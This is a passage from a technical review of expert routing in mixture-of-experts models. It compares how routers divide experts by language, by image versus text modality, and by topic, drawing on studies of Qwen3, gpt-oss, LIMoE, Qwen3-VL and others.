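The normalized curves show where languages separate but give little indication of how strongly. Routing to individual experts gives a better measure of the strength. For each expert, Bandarkar and colleagues subtracted the share of English tokens routed to it from the share of another language's tokens. They called the expert multilingual if the difference exceeded 0.3 for any of the languages.

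To meet this threshold in gpt-oss, where an even share is 12.5% of tokens, an expert that receives an even share of English tokens would need more than 42.5% of the tokens in some other language. Still, 63 of the model's 768 experts (about 8%) meet it. In Qwen3, multilingual experts are less common in the middle layers than in the early and late layers, and those in the middle have weaker preferences.

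A layer can divide by language through a few strongly skewed experts, while most experts show little difference between languages. In one comparison of Swahili with English, three experts in a layer had a large preference for Swahili, and most of the rest had a slight preference for English.

### Languages the models handle badly

The depth of the U varies with how well a model performs in the language. Bandarkar and colleagues measured accuracy with Belebele, a reading-comprehension test whose passages come from FLORES, so they could compare routing and accuracy on the same texts. In all four models, accuracy tends to be higher for languages whose routing in the middle layers diverges less from that of English.

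The correlation is strongest in OLMoE, at −0.95 to −0.80 in every middle layer, and weakest in gpt-oss, at −0.60 to −0.40. Phi and Qwen3 fall in between. With only 12 languages, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so most of gpt-oss's range is not significant. Bambara is the extreme case, since the models do little better than chance on its Belebele questions and route it very differently from English at every depth.

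Relatedness to English matters, but it is probably not the main cause of this pattern. French is both closer to English than Bambara is and better represented in training data, so comparisons with English alone can't separate the two effects. When Bandarkar and colleagues measured divergence from Chinese or French instead, the plots looked much the same, if a little flatter. If resemblance to English were the main cause, changing the reference language should have rearranged them. The curves flatten further when the reference is a low-resource language, which fits the idea that languages the model knows well converge on a common set of experts.

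The correlation might arise because sharing experts with English improves comprehension, or because more training text both improves comprehension and brings the routing closer to that of English. The researchers tried to distinguish between these explanations by steering the routers.

### Why other languages crowd onto fewer experts

Routing also differs between English and other languages within a single sentence. Bandarkar and colleagues computed the entropy of the router's weights for each token and averaged it across tokens. This entropy falls from layer to layer, which their normalized divergence corrects for. The fall is much faster in languages other than English, with a particularly large drop in the last layer.

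This alone does not mean that other languages use fewer experts in total, because a router could put most of its weight on a few experts for each token but choose different experts for different tokens. To check, the researchers drew 500 pairs of tokens from each sentence and computed the Jaccard similarity between the experts selected for the two tokens. For Phi, which selects two of 16 experts per token, two random selections would have an average similarity of 0.09. If a language used only four experts, evenly, the average would be 0.39.

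Tokens within other languages are generally routed to more similar sets of experts than English tokens are, and in the last layers the sets are far more similar. The similarity is highest for the languages with the least training data. So in late layers, tokens in a language such as Bambara are routed decisively and to much the same experts.

According to Bandarkar and colleagues, the likely reason is load balancing combined with mostly English training data. Suppose that 90% of a model's training tokens are English and that training keeps 16 experts equally busy. If the experts divided completely by language, English would take up the equivalent of 14.4 experts, leaving 1.6 for all other languages. A Thai token would then have far fewer specialized experts available than an English token. The effect should be strongest where languages are most separate, which in most of these models is the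 last layers.

The same arithmetic gives English about half of the decoder experts in a translation model. For the general-purpose models, this explanation remains an inference, because the study did not vary the language mix to see whether agreement changed with it. Tokenization could also contribute, since a tokenizer may break Odia into short fragments that resemble one another more than whole English words do. That would raise agreement at any depth, but it is less clear why it would produce a jump at the end.

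Chen and colleagues provide some support for the crowding explanation. They pooled the expert selections for each language before computing entropy, so the entropy directly reflects how widely a language spreads over Qwen3's experts. English and Chinese spread the most, other languages with plenty of training data somewhat less, and Swahili and Bengali much less. The entropy stays fairly steady through the early and middle layers, then falls towards the top layers.

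### Who has exclusive experts?

Entropy does not measure whether a language shares its few experts with other languages, so Chen and colleagues counted exclusive experts in Qwen3, using all 900 Belebele items in each of ten languages. They counted an expert as exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 0.4 of the expert's routing frequencies, summed over the ten languages. Such an expert receives the language's tokens at more than six times its average rate for the other nine.

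The number of exclusive experts also follows a U shape. For almost all of the ten languages, it is relatively high in the early layers, falls to a minimum in the middle and rises again towards the end.

The researchers also grouped the languages by resource level. English and Chinese are "dominant", German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Arabic are high-resource, and Swahili and Bengali are low-resource. The high-resource languages have very few exclusive experts, although the model often does well in them. Chen and colleagues conclude that these languages rely on experts they share with English and Chinese. Swahili and Bengali have more exclusive experts, but the model performs worse in them, which the researchers take as a sign that these two languages are poorly integrated into the shared experts.

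It is unclear whether dominant or low-resource languages have the most exclusive experts. According to the main text, dominant languages have the most, but according to the appendix, which totals over all layers, low-resource languages do. Averaging over layers instead of summing should not change the order of two groups with two languages each, so the statements are hard to reconcile. In both, low-resource languages have more exclusive experts than high-resource ones.

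Part of that difference may come from the choice of languages. An expert that receives 30% of the tokens in each of French, Spanish and German, and almost none in the other languages, scores only about 0.33 for each of the three, so it is exclusive to none of them. Swahili and Bengali have no close relative among the ten languages, so experts that they would share with relatives can appear exclusive. Adding Assamese, a close relative of Bengali, could lower Bengali's count without any change in the model. The choice of languages can't be the whole explanation, because Korean and Arabic also have no close relatives in the set, yet they have few exclusive experts.

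An expert's label also reflects only the languages the study included. Swahili, like Kongo in the translation model, probably has too little training text to fill one expert's share of the load, so a "Swahili" expert has probably processed other material too, possibly in dozens of languages the study left out.

### Do related languages share experts?

General-purpose models divide experts by language to some extent, but the groups don't closely follow language families. Chen and colleagues compared 13 languages in Qwen3's final layer and found blocks of languages with similar routing. Russian and Ukrainian form one block, and Japanese, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese form another. The researchers describe this as alignment by family, which fits Russian and Ukrainian but not Japanese and Chinese, which aren't closely related. Japanese and Chinese do share characters and much vocabulary,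 so writing system explains the blocks at least as well.

One would also expect languages to be especially distinct in the final layer. Bandarkar and colleagues found that relatedness still matters in the middle layers, where Bengali is much closer to Assamese than to French. Arabic written in the Latin alphabet is likewise closer to standard Arabic than unrelated languages are to each other.

Srivastava, Kuchelev and colleagues (2024) tested many more languages with LOLA, a decoder-only model they trained on 167 languages. Every second one of its 24 layers is a mixture-of-experts layer with 16 experts, and each token uses one expert per layer. For 106 languages, they recorded how active each of the 192 experts was and used this to compute the distance between every pair of languages. They then compared these distances with the languages' positions in a standard language family tree.

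| Languages included | Number | Correlation with family-tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| All those tested | 106 | 0.27 |
| At least 10,000 training documents | 93 | 0.28 |
| At least 100,000 training documents | 48 | 0.35 |
| At least 1 million training documents | 23 | 0.55 |

Srivastava and colleagues call the overall correlation weak. A correlation of 0.27 means family distance accounts for only about 7% of the variation in routing distance, and even 0.55 corresponds to about 30%. Some individual results are still convincing. Portuguese is closer to Spanish, French, Italian and Romanian than to any of the other 18 languages in the best-resourced group, and Swedish is very close to Danish. Arabic and Persian are also fairly close, although they belong to different families.

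The rise from 0.27 to 0.55 may show that routers learn family structure when they have enough data, but it may also reflect the change in the set of languages. Of the 23 best-resourced languages, 16 are Indo-European, and nearly half of all the pairs share a family. The tree distance between languages without a common ancestor is always 1, however similar their vocabulary, script or grammar. The family tree is therefore more likely to match the routing in a set with fewer such pairs, whatever the amount of training data.

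LOLA weakens the general conclusion one might draw from ST-MoE. It uses load balancing and covers many languages, without a translation task or language tags, yet its routing still measurably reflects language. Its experts' language preferences are loose, and experts that favour some languages may also process others.

### A shared space for meaning

Research on dense models, which have one feed-forward network in each layer and no routers, suggests why languages that are processed separately at the start and end of a model might use the same experts in between. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that language models map different kinds of input into a shared space where things with similar meanings lie close together. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience that one region of the brain integrates meaning from separate systems such as vision and hearing.

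They tested this with 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, which professionals had translated. For each sentence they took the hidden state at the last token and asked whether it was closer to the translation than to an unrelated sentence:

$$\cos(h_{\text{sentence}}, h_{\text{translation}}) > \cos(h_{\text{sentence}}, h_{\text{unrelated}})$$

The comparison with unrelated sentences is necessary because hidden states in the same layer can all be fairly similar. In all four models, the extra similarity of translations over unrelated sentences was greatest in the middle layers. Llama-2 and Llama-3 learned mainly from English and Baichuan-2 mainly from Chinese. BLOOM learned from a more balanced mix of languages, so the effect doesn't require one dominant language.

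A second experiment used the "logit lens", which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to find the words it is closest to. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its hidden states between layers 17 and 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word, and this changed only at the very end of the network. In Baichuan-2, by contrast, English text produced intermediate states that were closer to Chinese.

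If French and English versions of a sentence have nearly the same hidden states in the middle of a model, its linear routers can hardly send them to different experts. Bandarkar and colleagues offer this explanation for the bottom of the U. It also fits Bambara, since a model that can't interpret a language can't map it to the right place in the shared space.

However, Wu and colleagues showed only that translations have more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences do, not that those states are nearly identical. The hidden states could still contain enough information about language for a router to use. The low divergence in the middle layers is therefore a separate finding that routers there make little use of whatever differences remain.

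Low divergence doesn't prove that routing follows meaning, either. If a layer sent every sentence to the same experts, much as Phi's first layer does, translations would match perfectly, but so would unrelated sentences. However, routing for medical and mathematical text differs most from routing for general text in the middle layers, so routers there do respond to something about the content. Wu and colleagues compared the hidden states of translations with those of unrelated sentences, but the routing experiment lacks such a comparison. Making it in the same mixture-of-experts models would be a better test.

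### What a whole-model average hides

If languages separate in some layers and overlap in others, a single figure for the whole model can be misleading. Suppose the plain divergence between two languages in a 48-layer model is 0.3 bits in each of the 20 outer layers and 0.03 bits in each of the 28 middle ones. The average is 0.14 bits, which is far from the value in any layer.

LOLA's correlations pool the experts of every layer, so if only some layers divide experts by language family, the others dilute the result. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) goes further and averages a score for each expert across layers. The score compares the weight an expert receives for Hebrew with its weight for English, and experts scoring within 0.1 of zero count as neutral.

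| Base model | Favour Hebrew | Favour English | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | 18 | 16 | 94 |

The figures suggest that the Qwen model divides its experts between the two languages more strongly than Nemotron does, so the strength of the division varies between developers. But experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated, so averaging over layers mixes different experts. If expert 5 favours Hebrew in the second layer and English in the fortieth, the average can look neutral even though both experts have a clear preference.

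Results from a single layer can mislead in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues found language blocks in Qwen3's last layer, but in layer 25 the same languages use much more similar experts. The boundaries of the middle layers are also approximate. For Qwen3, Bandarkar and colleagues take layers 8 to 35 as the middle, whereas Chen and colleagues steer the routers in layers 11 to 40, counting from one.

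How much more language affects routing than topic does also depends on depth. Routing is most similar across languages in the middle layers, where topic affects it most. The gap must therefore narrow there, and it could disappear for languages in which a model performs well.

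## Do experts in vision-language models divide by modality?

Experts in vision-language models do divide by modality, and more consistently than they divide by language. In the three current models that Ge and colleagues examined, image and text tokens spread differently over the experts in every layer, including the middle layers, where tokens from languages that a model handles well go to much the same experts. But the division is far from complete. In Qwen3-VL, vision-exclusive experts account for only a quarter of the selections for image tokens.

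Some designers build the division by modality into their models. Ge and colleagues cite two examples, MoIIE ("mixture of intra- and inter-modality experts") and SMoES ("soft modality-guided expert specialization"). Because these divisions are imposed, they are not evidence of what routers learn without such guidance.

### Unstable text experts in LIMoE

Google's LIMoE (Language-Image Mixture of Experts) is an early case of emergent division. In *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2022) trained it to match images with their captions. A small input layer for each modality turns words or image patches into vectors, and a single stack of layers then processes both. An image and its caption pass through the model separately, so attention never mixes them, unlike in a vision-language chat model.

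The training is contrastive. The model produces one vector $u_j$ for each image in a batch and one vector $v_j$ for each caption, and the loss for pair $j$ is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{e^{u_j \cdot v_j / T}}{\sum_k e^{u_j \cdot v_k / T}} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{e^{u_j \cdot v_j / T}}{\sum_k e^{u_k \cdot v_j / T}}$$

where $T$ is a learned scale. The first term is small when the image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second does the same for the caption. This objective rewards the model for bringing images and text together at the end of the network. Experts for a single modality emerged anyway, alongside others that processed both.

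LIMoE had trouble with text tokens at first. Each expert has room for a fixed number of tokens per batch, and the layer drops any excess, so those tokens get no expert output. Captions are short, so the training data contained 3 to 17 times as many image tokens as text tokens. Suppose each image has 196 tokens and each caption 16, and a layer has 32 experts, each with room for exactly an even share, or 6.6 tokens per image-caption pair. If all the text goes to one expert, the layer drops about 59% of it, while the other 31 experts share the image tokens evenly and have unused room.

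This failure barely raises the ordinary load-balancing loss. By the formula given earlier, this layer's loss is 1.06, compared with 1 for a perfectly even spread. Mustafa and colleagues saw a more extreme version in practice. In their standard setup, the router could bring a similar loss to within 0.5% of its minimum by balancing the image tokens perfectly and dropping all the text.

With the standard losses alone, modality experts appeared but the router often changed which ones it preferred for text. Training was unstable, and many text tokens went unprocessed. The remedy was two further losses, which the researchers compute for each modality separately. Let $p(x_i)$ be the router's weights for token $i$, let $\bar{p}$ be their average over the $n$ tokens of one modality in the batch, and let $H$ be the entropy. Then

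$$\Omega_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(p(x_i)\big), \qquad \Omega_{\text{global}} = -H(\bar{p})$$

The local loss is low when the router concentrates each token's routing probability on few experts, and the global loss is low when the tokens together use many experts. Simple cases with four experts show why training needs both.

| Router weights for text tokens | Local loss | Global loss | Sum |
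|---|---|---|---|
| Every token puts all its weight on expert 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every token spreads its weight evenly over all four | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Half the tokens choose expert 1, half choose expert 2 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| A quarter of the tokens choose each expert | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 |

In LIMoE, adding the local loss for text stopped the router from switching between experts. But all text tokens in the layer then went to a single expert, as in the first row, and even more of them were lost than before. Adding the global loss spread the text over several experts while each token's routing stayed decisive.

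Text doesn't need every expert, so Mustafa and colleagues replace the global loss with $\max\{0,\, \tau - H(\bar{p})\}$, which is zero once the entropy reaches a threshold $\tau$. An even spread over $S$ experts has an entropy of $\log S$, so setting $\tau = \log 9$ encourages text to use the equivalent of at least nine experts. The number of experts that text used followed this setting closely. The threshold made no difference for images, because their entropy was already high.

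The specialization in LIMoE's final version is therefore only partly emergent. The extra losses use the modality of each token, and their threshold largely determines how many experts process text. The runs with the standard losses are stronger evidence, because those losses don't distinguish between images and text and modality experts still formed.

The imbalance between the numbers of image and text tokens does not fully explain the instability. The researchers varied the number of image tokens and measured each model's accuracy at classifying photographs by matching them to category names. With 196 image tokens to 16 text tokens, accuracy was 17.5% with the standard losses and 57.2% with the entropy losses. With 16 of each, accuracy was still lower with the standard losses, at 26.8% compared with 40.7%. The researchers left open why text and images behave so differently in the router.

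Mustafa and colleagues also tried giving each modality its own pool of experts. Accuracy was 56.8%, nearly the same as the 56.9% average for the shared pool, and training was stable without the extra losses. So in this model, letting the router divide the experts by modality was no more accurate than dividing them by hand. The researchers still preferred the shared pool because separate pools are harder to extend to many modalities and tasks.

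### More experts for text than for images

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that reads and generates both text and images. It learned text by predicting the next token and images by removing noise added during training. The model has 13.5 billion parameters and uses 1.5 billion of them per token. Each layer has 256 experts and uses 16 of them per token. The model learned from a trillion tokens, half from plain text and half from video, captioned images and a little navigation data. Because it was trained from scratch, it can't have inherited its division of experts from a text-only language model, as many vision-language models could.

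To classify the experts, the researchers recorded how often each one was selected for text from web pages and for images from a captioned collection. With $R_{\text{text}}$ and $R_{\text{image}}$ as an expert's shares of the selections for each modality, its score is

$$S = \frac{R_{\text{text}} - R_{\text{image}}}{R_{\text{text}} + R_{\text{image}}}$$

An expert with a score above 0.5 counts as a text expert, one below −0.5 as a vision expert, and anything in between as multimodal. The score is twice the balanced text share, minus one, so a text expert has a balanced text share above 75%, which means its share of text selections is more than three times its share of image selections.

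By this rule, most experts are text experts, and considerably fewer are vision experts. Text experts dominate the early layers, while later layers contain progressively more vision and multimodal experts.

Tong and colleagues link the surplus of text experts to their separate finding that language benefits more from additional parameters and vision more from additional data. That is plausible, but the surplus also has implications for load. If half of all tokens were text, either the multimodal experts processed more image tokens than text tokens, or image tokens were concentrated on fewer experts that each processed more tokens, despite the model's load-balancing loss.

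They interpret the change with depth as a strategy of separating the modalities first and integrating them later. The routing supports only part of this interpretation, because an expert that receives both images and text does not combine them. Only attention does that, and it operates in every layer. The growing number of vision experts towards the end also fits the model's task, since its last layers have to produce image content as well as words.

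This model has one always-on expert for text and another for images. Those two could influence the division among the roughly 250 other experts, but they can't account for it. In a smaller test, giving each modality its own always-on expert lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 14.80 to 14.79 compared with having none.

Further measurements suggest that the vision experts respond to images in general more than to a particular task. The experts the model selects most often when generating an image are largely those it selects when describing one, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. An expert's selection rate also changes little with the amount of noise in the image, typically varying by about 15% of its average across ten noise levels.

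In this model, unlike in LIMoE, a learned division did much better than an imposed one. Replacing a shared feed-forward network with one for text and one for images lowered perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13, and a better image encoder lowered it to 15.06. Switching to a mixture of experts then lowered it to 12.49 and raised the score on DPGBench, an image-generation test, from 0.57 to 0.63. All versions used the same amount of computation, but the standard mixture-of-experts model has 13.5 billion parameters, while the version with two fixed networks has 2.3 billion. The extra capacity may well explain more of the gain than the learned division does.

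### Maps of three current models

Two groups of researchers have studied how Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma-4 route image and text tokens. Marsili and colleagues sorted all 6,144 experts in Qwen3-VL by the share of their tokens that were text, using equal samples of text and image tokens. The distribution has two peaks, with 462 experts between 0 and 5% text and 433 between 60 and 65%. If routing did not depend on modality, the experts would cluster around 50%.

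Hartigan's dip test confirms that the distribution has more than one peak. The test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. For Qwen3-VL, this gap is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. With thousands of experts, even a gap this small is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it doesn't show that the experts form two well-separated groups. Gemma-4's distribution also has two peaks, with a somewhat larger gap of 0.0214.

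Experts in the first peak receive almost no text, but those in the second still receive well over a third of their balanced traffic from images. The second group would count as multimodal under Tong and colleagues' rule.

Much of that second peak follows from arithmetic. Ge and colleagues report that the 727 vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL receive 24.8% of image selections but only 0.6% of text selections. The other experts therefore receive 75.2% of image selections and 99.4% of text selections. Their combined balanced text share is 99.4 / (99.4 + 75.2), or 57%, even if none of them has an affinity for text. The peak at 60–65% is only slightly higher.

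Kimi-VL's distribution is closer to a single peak, and most of its experts are neutral. Marsili and colleagues suggest that this may be because it has only 64 experts per layer, half as many as the other two. This is hard to test with one small model and two larger ones, because the models also differ in other ways. In all three, most experts stay on the same side of the 50% line when the image size changes, so the preferences do not depend on how many patches each image contributes.

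Ge and colleagues counted the experts at both extremes of the balanced text share. They also report the effective number of experts that images use in a layer, which is the number of evenly used experts that would give the same entropy.

| Model | Experts in total | At most 5% text | At least 95% text | Vision-exclusive | Effective experts per layer for images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 6,144 | 983 (16.0%) | 89 (1.4%) | 727 (11.8%) | 96 of 128 |
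| Kimi-VL | 1,664 | 208 (12.5%) | 9 (0.5%) | 144 (8.7%) | 55 of 64 |
| Gemma-4 | 3,840 | 292 (7.6%) | 521 (13.6%) | 123 (3.2%) | 35 of 128 |

In each model, roughly four fifths or more of the experts lie between the extremes. These often include the experts that images use most. Across the layers of Qwen3-VL, the 16 experts per layer with the highest image load include 344 that are vision-exclusive and 424 that text also uses. The two groups receive about the same share of image selections.

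Models differ in which modality has more experts that process little else. Image-leaning experts far outnumber text-leaning ones in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, while Gemma-4 and Tong and colleagues' model have more text-leaning experts. The difference reflects how widely images spread across experts, as the last column of the table shows. Images in Gemma-4 concentrate on relatively few experts, leaving many that process almost only text. In Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, images spread over most of the experts, so few remain for text alone. Load balancing contributes to that spread, and it accounts for most of Kimi-VL's vision-exclusive experts.

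### Why one study counts twice as many vision experts

Marsili and colleagues find 462 experts in Qwen3-VL with a text share of 0 to 5%, while Ge and colleagues find 983. Ge and colleagues describe Marsili and colleagues' measure as a raw text share, but it equals the balanced share because Marsili and colleagues sampled equal numbers of image and text tokens. The gap therefore can't be explained by how text share is defined or by the token mix.

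The choice of text is a more likely explanation. Ge and colleagues took their text from 600 prompts that each ask a question about a picture. The prompts contain about 427,000 image tokens and, at 18 image tokens per text token, about 24,000 text tokens, or 40 per prompt. Short questions about pictures resemble one another and probably use a limited range of experts. Marsili and colleagues used text from more varied sources, including medical and school science exams, arithmetic problems and legal questions. More varied text will use more experts, so fewer will appear to be reserved for images.

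Other measurements by Ge and colleagues support this. The vision-exclusive experts receive 0.6% of the selections for text in their image prompts, but 1 to 4% of those for ordinary text. At 0.6%, these experts have a combined balanced text share of 0.6 / (0.6 + 24.8), or about 2%. At 2.7%, the rate measured on a set of ordinary chat prompts, the share would be about 10%. Changing only the text could therefore move many experts out of the 0–5% range.

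Sample size probably matters less. With 3,840 tokens per modality and eight selections per token, an average expert in Qwen3-VL is selected 240 times for each modality. If an expert is selected 240 times for image tokens and its true text share is 5%, chance would typically shift the estimated share by only one or two percentage points. That could move experts near the boundary into or out of the range, but is unlikely to halve the number in it. The images also differ, since Marsili and colleagues included tissue samples, flowers and diagrams, while Ge and colleagues used mostly photographs and scenes.

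Counts based on other rules are even harder to compare, as the thresholds show when expressed on one scale.

| Study | Label or group | Balanced text share |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Vision expert | below 25% |
| Tong and colleagues | Text expert | above 75% |
| Marsili and colleagues | Image-leaning peak | 0–5% |
| Marsili and colleagues | Text-leaning peak | 60–65% |
| Ge and colleagues | Image-leaning | at most 5% |
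| Ge and colleagues | Text-leaning | at least 95% |
| Ge and colleagues | Vision-exclusive | below 9%, with an above-even share of image selections |

An expert with a text share of 20% is a vision expert for Tong and colleagues but belongs to none of the other groups.

### Separation in the middle layers

Divergence does not depend on a choice of threshold. In all three models, Ge and colleagues find a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.2 to 0.5 bits between image and text routing in every layer, which is a strong division by the standard of the earlier worked examples. Unlike the divergence between languages that a model knows well, it stays well above zero in the middle layers.

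This is somewhat surprising given the semantic hub hypothesis, which Wu and colleagues proposed for images as well as languages. Under that hypothesis, we would expect images and words with similar meanings to go to the same experts in the middle layers. The routing results suggest that their hidden states still differ considerably there, despite any shared meaning.

The comparison with languages is not quite fair, because the language studies used translations, which have the same content, while a picture and a question about it have different content. Ge and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison in a few of their tests. They presented the same concepts as photographs, captions and ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). They also converted the ASCII art into images, so that the model received the same drawings as image tokens.

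Image tokens use the vision-exclusive experts at 1.3 to 4.6 times the even rate, whether they come from a photograph or an image of ASCII art. Text in image prompts uses them at 0.05 to 0.2 times the even rate. ASCII art typed as text uses them at 0.8 to 1.2 times the even rate, well above captions for the same concepts. So the subject of a picture does not explain why it goes to these experts, and how much a drawing uses them depends partly on whether it enters the model as an image or as text.

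ASCII art, however, is text that reaches "vision" experts far more often than ordinary words do. The shapes it depicts don't explain this, because the routing hardly changed (a divergence of 0.011 to 0.014 bits) when Ge and colleagues made the drawings unrecognizable by shuffling the characters in each line. They conclude that these experts respond to runs of characters that aren't language.

Experts in these models divide strongly and persistently by modality, but they can divide just as strongly between two kinds of text. In the same test, ASCII art differs from every other kind of text tested by 0.3 to 0.5 bits, about as much as images differ from text.

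## Do experts divide by topic as clearly?

In text, experts divide by topic, but less clearly than by language. Within images, they divide strongly by subject. There is less evidence for topic than for language or modality, because few studies measure topic alongside either in the same model. Papers usually use the term "domain", which is looser than "topic" because it can cover a text's format, such as exam questions or contracts, as well as its subject.

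### Medicine and mathematics compared with languages

Bandarkar and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison with language. They compared general text, from the English half of FLORES, with medical instructions and school mathematics problems, using the same normalized divergence as in their language study. Both topics diverge from general English less than other languages do, but the researchers give no figures for the difference, so its size is unclear. The divergence for topics peaks in the middle layers, where the U-shaped curve for languages is lowest.

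The medical and mathematical collections differ from FLORES in format as well as subject, which should raise the divergence for topics. Even so, it is lower than the divergence for languages.

Other features of the comparison make language differences look larger relative to topic differences. The 12 languages include some that the models handle badly and route unusually, such as Bambara, while English medical and mathematical texts are probably familiar to all four models. Noise may also inflate the language figures, because they compare single sentences, and chance differences between a few dozen tokens increase the measured divergence. The medical and mathematical texts have no matching general sentences. If the researchers compared averages over whole collections instead, as they did when counting experts, the topic figures would contain less of this noise.

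Bandarkar and colleagues identified topic experts with the same rule they had used for languages. An expert qualifies if its share of tokens is more than 0.3 higher for mathematics or medicine than for general English. Topic experts are spread more evenly over the layers than multilingual ones and are generally less specialized. At this threshold, no expert in any of the four models is both a topic expert and a multilingual one.

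The researchers take this lack of overlap as strong evidence that models keep language and task skills apart, but the evidence from any single model is weaker than it looks. In gpt-oss, 9 of the 768 experts qualify as mathematics experts and 63 as multilingual experts. Nine experts chosen at random would include none of the 63 about 46% of the time. Finding no overlap in four models is harder to attribute to chance, but the high threshold keeps the sets small. An expert whose share of tokens is 0.2 higher for both Thai and mathematics would be in neither set.

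The counts also don't show that gpt-oss has seven times as many experts for a language as for a topic. An expert is classed as multilingual if it passes the threshold for any one of at least a dozen languages, so there could be as few as five experts per language on average, fewer than mathematics has.

### Words group by grammar, images by subject

Marsili and colleagues compared topic with grammar, using the hidden states that the routers receive. They measured how often a token's nearest neighbours share its label:

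$$P_k = \frac{1}{Nk} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[\, y_j = y_i \,]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ hidden states closest to that of token $i$, and $y_i$ is the token's label. If 6 of a noun's 10 nearest neighbours are also nouns, its score is 0.6. If there were 12 equally common labels and the hidden states were unrelated to them, the average score would be about 0.08.

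For text tokens in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, the score is higher when the labels are 12 parts of speech than when they are the 12 datasets the tokens came from. But the datasets are poor topic labels because three of them are medical, so a token from one medical exam whose neighbour comes from another counts as a mismatch. When Marsili and colleagues grouped tokens into mathematics, medicine and remote sensing (aerial and satellite images and questions about them), part of speech scored only slightly higher, so grammar organizes text only slightly more than topic does.

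Neighbouring image patches, by contrast, match by dataset far more often than by average colour or position in the picture. Topic also ranks above colour and position when the labels are the three domains instead of the datasets. The score may overstate the role of topic, because a patch's neighbours can include other patches of the same picture, which always come from the same dataset.

These results concern hidden states, and a router might not use much of the structure in them. In a second experiment, Marsili and colleagues measured routing directly, using 100 images from each of 200 object classes in TinyImageNet, a standard collection of small photographs. They counted an expert as active for an image if it received at least a set number of the image's patches, and included it in a class's set if it was active for at least 60% of that class's images. They repeated the analysis with five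 patch thresholds, from 3 to 16.

For each of the 19,900 pairs of classes, they computed the Jaccard similarity $J(a,b)$ between the two sets of experts and standardized it:

$$Z(a,b) = \frac{J(a,b) - \mu_{a,b}}{\sigma}$$

The term $\mu_{a,b}$ is the average overlap of the two classes with all the others, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over all pairs. If jellyfish and sea slugs overlap by 0.60, their average overlap with other classes is 0.45, and the standard deviation is 0.05, then their score is 3.

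Related classes share more experts. This sharing score tends to fall as the distance between two classes grows in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The correlation is −0.38 in Qwen3-VL, −0.35 in Kimi-VL and −0.34 in Gemma-4. In Qwen3-VL, several of the five related pairs examined closely score above 3 in the intermediate layers. Some of these pairs look alike, such as trains and freight cars, but others, such as jellyfish and sea slugs, do not.

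A correlation of −0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in overlap, so most of that variation depends on something else. Related things also tend to look alike. A tabby cat and a golden retriever, for example, differ in shape but both have fur. The experiment doesn't control for this visual similarity across all the pairs. Still, the classes come from one collection with one image format, which removes the main weakness of comparisons between datasets.

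Marsili and colleagues also compared the effects of topic and modality on how a router distributes weight among the experts it selects. The router gives its top-ranked expert a larger share of the weight for text tokens than for image patches, while within each modality the distributions for medicine, mathematics and remote sensing are similar. Modality therefore affects how concentrated the weights are more than topic does. The measurement doesn't show which experts the router selects, so two topics with the same pattern of weights could still use entirely different experts.

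### A standing committee for every subject?

Doubts about whether experts specialize by topic go back at least to Mixtral, which Mistral AI described in 2024. Marsili and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, report that Mixtral's experts specialized by token type and part of speech, which are narrower categories than topic.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a small "standing committee" of experts dominates routing whatever the subject. They tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite using text from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 64 experts per layer, selects six of them, and adds two that are always on.

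For each question, they recorded the router's weights over all experts at the last token, then averaged these within each domain. They compared the domains' top experts, taking as many per domain as the model selects per token. The average Jaccard similarity is 0.87 in all three models. In Qwen3, which selects eight experts per token, two domains typically share seven or eight of their top eight. The lowest similarity in Qwen3 is 0.53, or five to six shared experts.

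The committee consists of experts that rank among the top in more than 80% of the domains, excluding any that another of these experts beats on both average rank and consistency of rank. Committees have one to five experts. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a committee of four receives 70.5% of the routing weight.

That figure can't describe the model's traffic as a whole, because load balancing pushes four of 64 experts towards about 6% of all tokens. The likely explanation is that the study measured routing only at the last token. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same word or punctuation mark in every subject, and if these did, the study mostly compared tokens of the same kind. Bandarkar and colleagues decided against using only the last token because routing varies strongly with part of speech, token type and position. The study that reported the figure also admits a domain to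 the committee stage only if its routing vectors form a sufficiently distinct cluster, so routing still differs between subjects that share top experts.

In a follow-up, Wang, Xu and colleagues used web text in ten languages and treated four language groups, such as European and Asian, as domains. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had committees of one to four experts in every layer reported, including late layers, where languages usually separate. Since the method finds shared committees even across languages such as Portuguese and Arabic, finding one shared by law and physics is not evidence that experts divide less clearly by topic than by language.

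The committees also change with the type of text. The study lists web-text committees for 14 layers, with 28 members in total. Only 8 of them are also on the exam committee for the same layer, though random committees of the same sizes would share only about one. Membership also changes with the number of experts OLMoE selects per token. When it selects six instead of the usual eight, only 39% of the original members remain.

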